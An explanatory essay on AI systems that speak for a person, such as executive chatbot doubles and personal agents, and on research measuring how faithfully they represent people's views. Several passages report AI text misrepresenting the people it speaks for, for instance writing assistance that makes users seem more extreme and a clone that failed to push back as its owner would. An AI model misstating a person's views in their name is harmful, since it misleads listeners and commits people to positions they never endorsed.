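# Identity, autonomy and consent when AI speaks on a person's behalf

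## What does it mean for an AI to speak on a person's behalf?

An AI speaks on a person's behalf when it writes or talks and other people take its words as that person's own, or as a stand-in for them. Such a system, called an AI representative, may be a drafting tool in an email program, an agent with access to someone's accounts, or a chatbot that imitates one individual. The represented person is the one the AI speaks for (research papers also use "source" or "target"), and the listener is whoever receives the words.

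Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin issuer Circle, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to build a bot that now represents him at work. He fed it his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications, and at first used it to help compose drafts. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he thought it captured his way of thinking and writing so well that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now try an idea on the bot before they bring it to him. Allaire says it is for everyone in the company "who wants to have a dialogue with me".

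The bot itself did not have to change between those two uses, but Allaire's role did. When the bot produced drafts, he could read each one before anyone else and cut any sentence he would never say. When an employee consults the bot, Allaire has not seen the answer it gives. This use helps both sides, since Allaire cannot meet everyone and an employee can test a half-formed idea without waiting for a meeting with him. Still, "with me" is a strong description of a conversation in which he takes no part.

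### From suggested replies to simulations

AI representatives differ most in how much they leave for the represented person to decide. Suggested replies leave a good deal. An email or messaging program offers a few short answers to an incoming message, such as "Sounds good" or "Can't make it", and the person taps one or ignores them all. The software writes every word, but it sends only what the person chooses, and the answers are short enough to check at a glance.

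Drafts work the same way at greater length. The person asks for a letter or a post, then reads, edits and sends what the AI writes. This is prior approval, meaning the person accepts the words before anyone receives them. Longer drafts take more checking, and someone reading quickly can miss a promise or an uncharacteristic phrase.

Agents can also send the message themselves. Some ask the person first, while others act under a standing permission, given in advance, to speak within stated limits.

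An AI clone is a representative that can hold whole conversations and is built from a person's data to imitate how that person talks, looks or thinks. Companies also sell clones as digital twins, avatars or doubles. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, sends people who want his advice to a clone called Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. When the journalist Sarah Kessler called it with an invented plan to sell peanut brittle to children, it objected, in a voice much like Rachitsky's, that her real customers were the parents. Rachitsky had no draft of that reply to approve beforehand. He could rely on later review, in which the represented person inspects, corrects or withdraws words already delivered, but he would have about 36,000 conversations a year to read.

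People build clones for ordinary reasons. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers prospective clients who cannot afford her fee to her clone. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail advisory firm, charges $30 a month for access to his. Harvard Business School lets students in an online course practise their pitches on video avatars of its professors. But some people do not want to talk to a clone. When Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at the school, offered his clone for student meetings, it "didn't go very well" because the students wanted to meet him.

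How lifelike a representative is is a poor guide to how much control the person keeps. At the storage company Wasabi, a marketing executive used a video avatar of herself to address the sales team in Tokyo in Japanese, and the chief marketing officer presented by avatar at a board meeting he could not attend. A video avatar can deliver a fixed script that the person has approved word for word. In that respect it is closer to a draft than to Lennybot, though a speaker who cannot read Japanese has to trust the translation.

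People have the least control over an AI simulation of them when they cannot speak for themselves. Researchers have proposed models that would predict what treatment an unconscious patient would choose, and some families talk to chatbots of dead relatives. Neither the patient nor the relative can object to what the simulation says. Sensay, a start-up, plans to build AI versions of departing employees that stay on as a sort of consultant, but those employees could at least object.

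### What Dots and Muse may send

Two personal agents launched in the autumn of 2026 show how one product can occupy several of these positions, depending on its settings.

Muse, which Meta announced in September, runs on its own computer in the cloud and continues working on a task after the user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user. It keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. The user chooses whether Muse may only read emails or also send them, and Muse checks with the user before sending one. Revell (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, reported for Fox Business that Muse can send emails "autonomously", which seems to contradict Meta's account. Meta's account is the better guide to the product, but the two may be compatible. Muse could write the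 email and take every step towards sending it unaided, then wait for the user's approval, which would make the email close to a draft.

It is less clear when the user must approve what Muse says in a negotiation. Haggling over a used car takes many short messages, each making a claim or an offer in the owner's name. Meta's examples of sensitive actions are emails and purchases, not chat messages to a buyer. A separate program, the Sentinel, has to clear everything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user for permission "when needed". The Sentinel may therefore be the only check on some messages.

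OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "an extension of you". In the keynote covered by CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff. The two comparisons are not very consistent. A chief of staff writes under their own name, so the recipient knows that someone else chose the words. But an email that an agent sends from the user's account carries the user's name, and the recipient has no reason to suspect an intermediary unless someone adds a note.

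What a dot may send depends largely on the user. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), people define what their dots can do on their own and can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can review a dot's work and pause it at any time. The company's examples tend to include approval. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes one about an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and "sent it after his approval". In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI chose these examples, and they show that a dot can ask first but don't establish that it always does.

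How finely a user can set such limits is clearer for the apps that people connect to ChatGPT in general. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change.
- Allow read actions: it reads freely and asks before changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: it goes ahead with low-risk actions, while riskier ones may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
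- Allow all actions: it performs any supported action without further prompts.

Some actions, such as sending an email or a message, may need extra review. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include the most permissive level, though that level may be available for a single app. An approval prompt can also include an "Always allow" button, except for actions that require additional safety review. Clicking it once replaces prior approval with standing permission.

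### How builders make a clone

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. To make it sound like a particular person, a builder can change the text it starts from or change the model itself.

With prompting, the builder gives the model instructions ("answer as Maria, who is blunt and dislikes jargon") and samples of Maria's writing, and the model replies in that style. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so an edit to the instructions takes effect at the next reply.

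Retrieval helps when the archive is too large to include every time. Software cuts the person's stored messages into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, a vector, such that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the listener's question in the same way and scores each passage against it, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

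The best-scoring passages go into the prompt, so a question about hiring brings up what Maria has written about hiring. If she has never written about it, the search returns something less relevant, and the model may answer from its general training in her style. The search can also return an old passage expressing an opinion she has since dropped.

Fine-tuning changes the model. The builder continues its training on the person's own texts and adjusts its internal weights so that the words the person actually wrote become more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum

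L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the next word in the person's text and p is the probability the model gave it. This can capture habits of rhythm and vocabulary that instructions miss. It also makes the source harder to remove, since one regretted letter leaves its trace across many weights. And nothing in the sum measures whether the person would stand by a new sentence. It rewards resemblance to what they have already written.

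Builders combine these methods, and a news report that someone "trained" a double could mean any of them. Allaire calls his bot the "Jeremy Allaire skill". In Claude, skills are folders of instructions and reference files that the model consults when they are relevant, so his bot probably relies on prompting and retrieval. Commercial services don't show customers which method they use. Delphi, which Rachitsky uses, turns a customer's content and instructions into a chatbot with text and voice, while HeyGen and Synthesia produce a moving likeness. The archive often includes other people too, since internal communications like those Allaire supplied normally contain messages from or about colleagues.

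### Expressing, predicting and committing

Suppose an employee asks Allaire's bot whether her team should abandon a product, and the bot answers, "I'd drop it." That answer could serve any of three purposes.

The AI's text could express Allaire's view, but only if he holds that view and the words convey it. A person who dictates the gist of a letter and signs the AI's wording has expressed themselves, even if every phrase came from the software.

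The AI could predict what Allaire would probably answer, based on everything he has said and written. That prediction can be right even if he has never considered the question and so has not made up his mind.

The bot's answer could also commit Allaire. If the employee cancels a contract because of it, she may expect him to back her, and he may be obliged to. That depends on the authority he gave the bot and on what authority she could reasonably assume it had. How accurately the bot imitates him doesn't settle the question. A bot that sends an invoice, for example, demands payment in its user's name even if it doesn't imitate him at all.

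Much of the disagreement over AI representatives comes from judging one of these jobs by the standard of another. Fidelity is how closely the AI's words match what the person would have said. It is the right test for a prediction but a poor test of whether anyone authorised a promise.

### Identity, autonomy and consent

Researchers who study how people use computers have not agreed on what a self is. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviewed 102 papers on AI and the self from that field, published between 2013 and 2025. It found six framings of the self, and relationships between person and AI that ranged from fully separate to merged. The papers cover systems from simple scripted chatbots to large language models, so the review is more useful for its vocabulary than as evidence about AI clones. Three senses of identity matter most for AI that speaks in someone's name.

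Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. If a and b are numerically identical, they are one thing with two names, so whatever is true of a is true of b. A man holding an old photograph of himself as a boy is numerically identical to that boy, however much he has changed.

Narrative identity is the story a person uses to connect their past, present and plans into one life. *AI-Mediated Self* describes the self as giving people continuity across time. A person can remain numerically the same but no longer see their life as one connected story, as happens to some people after a religious conversion or a long illness.

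Social identity is who a person is to others, including their roles, their reputation and what people expect of them. Early research on online life drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described people presenting themselves differently on different "stages", and on Sherry Turkle's studies of users who tried out several selves online. So it is normal for people to present themselves differently at work and at home, and they did so before AI.

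Autonomy also has more than one meaning. It can mean control, where a person decides what happens in their name and can stop it, or it can mean acting on values that the person accepts on reflection. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone who hands all their correspondence to a trusted assistant gives up control of the wording but may still be acting on their own values. It is also possible to control every message by tapping "Sounds good" forty times a day, yet a person who does this may be agreeing to things they do not care about.

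Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person, as a patient's agreement separates surgery from assault. It normally counts only if the person understands what they are agreeing to, agrees freely and is capable of deciding. It also covers only what the person agreed to. Agreeing to an operation on the left knee does not cover the right one, and agreeing to the creation of an AI clone does not obviously cover everything the clone later says.

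Two of the four concerns that critics raise about AI representatives are identity fragmentation and loss of autonomy. Identity fragmentation is the loss of a single coherent identity, in the person's own eyes or in the eyes of others, because several versions of them act at once. The concern about autonomy is that a person who lets an AI speak for them gradually loses control of their life, or drifts towards positions that are easy for the software to produce.

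The other two are about particular statements. A person may read what the AI said in their name and not recognise themselves in it. Endorsement means that the represented person sees the words and accepts them as their own, and a misrepresentation is a statement they would reject if they saw and understood it. Approval can be missing even when the words are right. For example, the bot might tell an employee at Circle exactly what Allaire would have told her, on a day when he would have preferred to say nothing.

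## How well does the AI match the person, and would the person notice when it does not?

Researchers mostly use one of two methods to measure how well an AI matches the person it represents. Some ask people who know the person to tell the AI's messages from the real ones. Others ask the person and the AI the same questions and compare their answers. The two methods give rather different impressions of how good AI representatives are, and neither measures whether the person would accept the AI's words as their own.

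### Can friends tell the difference?

In the usual version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine can pass by sounding like any person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to sound like one particular person.

The game has three players who know one another. The target chats as themselves, while the impersonator pretends to be the target. The interrogator talks to both in the same chat room, where they appear only as X and Y, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is the target. The players have to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would reveal the target at once. If the interrogator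 guesses correctly, they and the target get $5 each. Otherwise the impersonator gets $10.

Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with only humans to see how well people do. Thirty participants, in ten groups of three who said they knew each other well, played 30 rounds. The interrogator picked the right person in 17 rounds, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.58). Interrogators who guessed wrong still reported 72% confidence on average. So it is not clear that friends can recognise each other from ten minutes of text about an elephant, and an AI that fools half its judges does only about as well as another friend would.

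The researchers then built an AI version of the paper's lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his autobiography, his results on a personality test and notes on his writing style, and software added relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played without knowing that an AI was involved. In 10 rounds, the AI took the author's place and a friend tried to imitate him. Interrogators chose the AI as the real author in 7 of these. In 20 other rounds, the AI played against the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13.

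Neither result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). The 95% confidence interval for the author's success rate runs from 43% to 82%, so his friends may be unable to tell the AI from him, or the AI may fool them less than one time in five. The author was typing in two chats at once during those rounds, which may have made him write a little less like himself.

The friends' later comments are more informative than the scores. Those who noticed something odd often thought the AI was exaggerating the author's habits. It used too many emojis, and it wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, whereas he tends to write it at the end. One friend called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, though the author "would've pushed back". For an AI that speaks for a person, failing to object seems worse than overusing emojis, because the AI may concede points the person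 would have contested. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to stay on topic.

Two other tests leave out the human impersonator. In one, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), judges chatted for three minutes with a single partner and decided whether it was the person they knew or an AI. There were 114 participants and 12 imitated people. The best system, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned on the person's messages and gave a searchable memory, passed as the person in 44% of chats. The best system that relied on prompting passed in 25%. The real people passed in only 71% of their chats, so the best imitation came closer to the real person than the 44% figure suggests on its own.

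*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one volunteer's ten-year archive of private messages. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed in with replies from five AI systems, and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first most often. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked one AI system's replies above the real ones. The panels were tiny and there was only one volunteer, but the difference between friends and strangers makes sense. An AI clone might well satisfy a new customer but seem wrong to a close colleague.

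Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues for this reason that a fidelity score belongs to the AI, the judge and the test conditions together. If a judge has to choose between the person and the AI and is right in a fraction *a* of cases, he defines how hard the two are to tell apart as

1 − |2a − 1|.

The score is 1 when the judge does no better than chance and 0 when the judge is always right. The author's friends were right in 65% of rounds, which gives a score of 0.70. The same AI would presumably have scored higher if strangers had judged it and lower if his family had.

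Guo and colleagues also found that a system can match a person's style better than the content of their answers, or the reverse. Fine-tuning was better at small talk, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieving old messages was better on questions about opinions and preferences. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model answered in the volunteer's style that it was into mysteries and sci-fi. The retrieval system found *The Lord of the Rings* in the archive, but its answer sounded less like the volunteer. Systems that combined both methods did best. Using more message history improved the match up to about eight years, after which it got slightly worse, perhaps because the person no longer talked as they did in the oldest messages.

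All three tests used old or small models. Current models would probably imitate people better, so it is safer to treat these results as a lower bound.

### Predicting a person's answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how well AI predicts a person's responses, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They put each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences into a model's prompt. They then asked this "twin" how the person would respond to new questions, and asked the person the same questions. The 19 studies covered 164 preregistered outcomes, such as willingness to share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

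For a question with a numerical scale, Peng and colleagues define accuracy as

1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, so the rest of the 500 answers added almost nothing on this measure.

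For each outcome, a correlation across all the participants measures whether people who gave higher answers had AI twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in relative terms, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for twins that had only the demographic facts. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome.

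A model can match a population's overall answers and still be wrong about individual members. In an invented example, four people rate a proposal from 1 to 7, and two models answer for them.

| | Real answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy | | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Model A produces exactly the same set of answers as the real people: a 2, a 3, a 5 and a 6. Its average is right, and so is its spread. A pollster would have nothing to complain about. But its correlation with the real answers is zero, as multiplying each person's distance from the average by the model's shows:

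(−2)(1) + (−1)(−2) + (1)(2) + (2)(−1) = 0.

If Model A spoke for Ana, it would tell people that she likes a proposal she dislikes. Model B gives everyone a 4 without using any information about them, yet it has the higher accuracy because 4 is never very far off.

The twins in these studies were more like Model B. Their answers varied less than the real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own.

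Some of the twins' errors were systematic. Their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they modelled, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. The answers were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If such twins were used to speak for people in a consultation about hiring software, they would probably overstate public support for it and be least accurate for people who already have less say.

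The twins can match group averages much better than they match individuals. According to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset behind these twins, they reproduced most of the average effects in a set of classic psychology experiments but reversed one, the sunk cost fallacy. This is useful for studying people in general, but it gives a person little assurance that their own twin will answer as they would.

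### Why other studies report much higher figures

Interview-based simulations seem to do far better. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* described AI agents that matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That figure comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since rerun their simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

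An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on subjects from their life story to their views on current issues. The participants also filled in surveys. A model was then given this material and predicted each person's answers to questions not included in it, taken from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. With both interview and survey data, the model picked the answer the person had given 72.8% of the time. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. This is a sensible benchmark, since nobody can expect a simulation to match a person's answers more consistently than the person does.

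Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 0.92, which sounds close to perfect. But giving everyone the commonest answer in the sample scores 59.3%, and on the same ratio that is already 0.75. A fairer reading starts from there:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67.

The simulation gets about two thirds of the way from having no information about the individual to matching the individual's own consistency. That is still a good result, far better than anything Peng and colleagues found.

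Correlations can also differ because of how they are calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier version of the Stanford work calculated its correlation across questions for each person, while they calculated theirs across people for each question. Suppose Ana answers three questions with 7, 5 and 1, and Ben answers them with 7, 3 and 1. A model that gives 7, 4 and 1 for both of them correlates at about 0.98 with each. It has learned which statements people generally agree with, but it gives Ana and Ben the same answer on the one question where they differ.

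The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, though. Park and colleagues tested whether their simulations reflected the individual or people in general, and found that richer material made them more like the individual. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic, uninformed simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

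The questions probably matter too. The attitude survey covers politics, religion and family, which people talk about when asked for their life story. The researchers estimate that the interviews state the answer outright for about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new questions that were further from what their twins had seen. They tried several models, including the more recent Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any setup was still only 0.232.

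Even the better simulations failed to predict how people would play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues found an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. Adding interviews and surveys did not help. These games are arguably the more relevant test for an agent like Muse, which haggles on its owner's behalf, because someone's views on religion are little help in predicting when they would walk away from a purchase.

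### Reaching the same outcome

Perhaps a representative doesn't need to say what the person would have said. A lawyer doesn't talk like her client, and the client mainly wants the right result. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) formalizes this idea by defining an AI as a good representative if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person.

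Let π describe how the real members of the group behave, meaning the probability π(u | x) that they say u in situation x. Let π̃ describe the same group with one or more members replaced by AI, and let τ be the procedure that turns what they say into an outcome ω. An exact clone would satisfy

π̃(u | x) = π(u | x) for every x and u.

Jarrett and colleagues think this is both too strict and too lax as a standard. It is too strict because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. An AI can write "I oppose this" where the person would have written "no way" without changing anything. It is too lax because real systems only come close to a match, and a small discrepancy in one turn can grow as the others respond to it. They propose to measure the gap in outcomes instead:

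gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] ).

Here Q assigns a value to the outcome for each participant, E is the expected value, and L measures the difference. The maximum means the AI has to do well under every procedure and every set of values under consideration. A gap of zero means perfect representation.

Their experiment used discussions in which groups of three to five people in Britain wrote opinions on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a statement intended to be acceptable to everyone, each member criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models on past criticisms and used them to write the criticisms for one member or for the whole group. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one participant agreed with the idea but worried that a severe tax would drive the wealthy off "these islands". The larger fine-tuned model's criticism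 also agreed, and added that the tax should not be severe enough to make people leave. The smaller model's criticism agreed and said the draft captured the nuances well, but left out the participant's worry. Another model estimated that, overall, participants would value revised statements based on the fine-tuned models' criticisms about as much as those based on the real ones. The participants themselves didn't judge the new statements.

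A more basic difficulty is that the definition suits people who care only about the result, and poorly serves those who want their objection on the record. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tends to disregard criticisms far from the rest, so replacing one person's criticism changed little whichever model wrote the replacement. Similarly, if a committee would vote four to one for a proposal, and the dissenter sends an AI that votes in favour, the proposal passes five to nil. The outcome under majority rule is the same, so the representation counts as flawless, though the dissenter would be furious. Adding a procedure that requires unanimity would expose the difference, so a lot depends on which procedures the maximum covers.

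Disagreement also tends to disappear when AI stands in for many people at once. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave current models detailed profiles of imaginary Koreans, balanced by sex, age group, education and region, and asked them questions from national surveys. Two simulated people who matched on all four traits chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people who matched in the same way. The researchers also built agents from the survey records of 498 participants in a 2017 public consultation on two nuclear reactors. Those agents failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions.

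*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes, and fine-tuned models predicted choices the volunteers had not yet made. The models did better than assuming that everyone backs every proposal from their own side. That is a modest bar, but treating a vote for a party as support for its whole programme relies on roughly the same assumption.

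### Would the person notice?

Jarrett and colleagues concede that human endorsement is the most secure basis for fidelity. If the represented person endorses the AI's words, the correlations may not matter much. Endorsement works only if people notice when the words are wrong, and many experiments suggest that they often don't.

The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, showed people the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants caught only 13% of these swaps at the time. Otherwise they gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

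People are somewhat more alert to changes in their stated convictions than in their choices between faces. When experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, participants caught between a third and a half of the changes. They accepted the other reversed answers, and some argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Wu also cites work in which false feedback of this kind shifted how people intended to vote, so a misstatement that someone fails to catch can become their opinion.

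Wu tried the same trick with AI-written text. Fifty participants read pairs of AI answers to a question and chose the better one. In four trials per participant, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants caught 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

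These were not the participants' own views, and they had little reason to care about the outcome, so the 91% failure rate is a poor guide to how people would treat an email that resigns from their job in their name. The moral and political experiments are closer to that case, and people missed at least half of the changes in them.

People may also notice a change without objecting to it. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine of Wu's participants could describe the swap although they had not reported any. Some others gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, as though they half remembered it. A person may likewise approve an AI's message despite a vague sense that something is wrong with it.

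The participants in these experiments had made a choice, and the experimenters falsified the record of it, but someone checking an AI's draft often has no earlier answer to compare it with. An employee who asks the AI to reply to a proposal may still be forming an opinion about the proposal while reading the reply. This probably does not make a misrepresentation easier to catch, although a person who knows an AI wrote the text might read it with more suspicion.

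### Accepting AI text as one's own

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested AI writing help in a setting much closer to everyday use. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. An AI then wrote its own paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. Participants had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then say which of the two paragraphs they preferred for communicating it.

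Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. When asked why, just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. These readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more extreme in their politics (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.8 points), less angry and considerably better educated. The effects were smaller when the AI had more input from the writer. The average shift was 10.5 points when the AI saw only a number for the person's agreement, and 4.8 when it had the full paragraph and instructions to rewrite it.

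The writers were happy to seem clearer, but they rated making their views look more extreme at an average of 35 on a scale of acceptability from 0 to 100. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to make views look more extreme did not change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it.

The study treats people's unaided paragraphs as the truth about them, but someone who struggles to write may hold a firm, well-reasoned view that comes out sounding hesitant. The AI's version could then be the more faithful one. Indeed, the effect on confidence was largest for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure. This probably explains part of the results, and it would also explain why so many writers felt that the AI had understood them. It can't explain all of the results, since it is hard to see why bad writing would systematically make people look more moderate than they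 are.

People can prefer a paragraph without feeling that they wrote it. Röttger and colleagues point to earlier studies in which writers kept a clear sense of control over AI-assisted text, so people may well feel that such text is theirs. But their own experiment suggests that this feeling is poor evidence that the text matches the writer's opinion. The writers had just stated their opinion in their own words, which should have made a mismatch easy to see, yet they left the AI's paragraph unchanged three times out of four.

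The same researchers then tried to reduce the distortion. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Generating several versions and selecting the least distorting one reduced the shifts that writers objected to, but it also made writers less willing to accept the text.

### Three separate tests

That last result is possible because fidelity and endorsement are different things. Fidelity also covers both sounding like a person and predicting what they would say. Suppose Maria, who is blunt, receives a job offer that she would accept. If her AI replies "No chance, the pay's insulting", it sounds like her but gets her decision wrong. It could instead get the decision right but sound nothing like her, by writing "I am delighted to accept this exciting opportunity".

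The AI could instead draft a polite request for a higher salary. That is neither Maria's style nor what she would have done, but she might read it, think it a better idea than her own, and send it. She would then have endorsed a message that barely resembles what she would have written. Conversely, an AI might predict, word for word, the furious reply Maria would have sent at midnight, and she might be very glad the next morning that it never went out.

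Improving one of these qualities can therefore leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Fine-tuning an AI on Maria's old messages helps it sound like her more than it helps it know her opinions. Training it on what she approves may teach it to write what pleases her, since people approve text that makes them sound clearer and more certain than they are.

The published scores also don't show how much a mismatch would matter to the person. Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues marked a twin's answer wrong whenever it differed from the person's. Some of those answers would have appalled the person, but others might have seemed acceptable, or like something they would have said on another day. Since people changed about one answer in five within two weeks, Brunet suggests that a long-term clone should match the range of things a person might say, with the right probabilities, rather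 than one particular reply. That is a reasonable goal for a simulation, but an email sent in Maria's name contains only one of those replies, and she may have to deal with the consequences.

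## What would it mean for a person's identity to fragment, and does it happen?

Suppose Maria, who is blunt and hates working late, lets an AI clone answer messages from her clients. The clone tells one client that she loves working late. The client now has an impression of Maria that her colleagues would find absurd, and remembers a friendly conversation with her that she knows nothing about. If Maria finds the transcript a month later, she may wonder whether she has become someone who likes working late.

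"Identity fragmentation" can refer to any of these, and each needs different evidence. A client can be wrong about Maria while she is clear about who she is, and she can have a thousand unread conversations on file without feeling any less like herself. Only the doubt she feels on reading the transcript affects her own view of herself. Maria has not become two people in any of these cases, because the clone has had a conversation that she has not and so is not numerically identical to her.

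### The study behind the term

Patrick Lee, Ning Ma, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon applied the term to AI clones in *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships* (2023). They presented 20 people with eight imagined scenarios involving clones, and the participants reflected on their emotions and on how the clones might affect their self-perception and relationships. The researchers' own summary for The Conversation names three risks:

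- Doppelgänger-phobia is fear of the clone itself and of what others might do with it. Participants worried that a clone could exploit their identity or displace them. Yoon told Dazed that the reaction comes when people realise clones "can commodify human identity".
- Identity fragmentation is a disturbance in a person's cohesive view of themselves, which the researchers attribute to a loss of uniqueness.
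- Living memories are clones of people the listener already knows. The listener may come away with a wrong picture of the person, or grow too attached to the clone.

The definition of fragmentation treats losing one's uniqueness and losing a coherent sense of self as the same thing, but either can happen without the other. Identical twins share a face and often a voice, but they rarely have trouble telling whose life is whose. Someone who is deeply confused about who they are may still be unlike anybody else. A clone could therefore make a person feel less special without fragmenting their sense of self.

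Imagined scenarios are a good way to find out what people would object to before anyone builds the product, and 20 people can easily think of a problem that the designers missed. But the scenarios can't show how often the problem would occur or how bad it would be. People tend to overestimate how much a future event will upset them, so the participants may have been more worried than real owners of clones would be. They could also have missed slow effects, such as a change in self-image over two years, which are hard to imagine during an interview.

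### Acting more like the clone

Yoon also worked on a later study that let some participants meet actual clones. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. Fourteen of them discussed eight designs for clones that would act on their behalf, such as one that would like and comment on friends' posts and another that would write excuses for turning down invitations. Six of the 14 then supplied 100 of their messages each, which the researchers used to prompt GPT-4 to talk like them. Three friends of each of the six chatted with that person's clone for five minutes, knowing that it was an AI. Afterwards, the six read what their clones had said.

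Liu and colleagues interpret the interviews using the communication theory of identity, which Michael Hecht and Kaitlin Phillips describe as dividing identity into four layers. The personal layer is how someone sees themselves, and the enacted layer is how they express themselves to others. The relational layer is who they are within their relationships, and the communal layer is what they share with a group, such as a profession. An identity gap is an inconsistency between layers, and people try to close it by changing what they do or how they think. Liu and colleagues treat a clone as an extension of the enacted layer.

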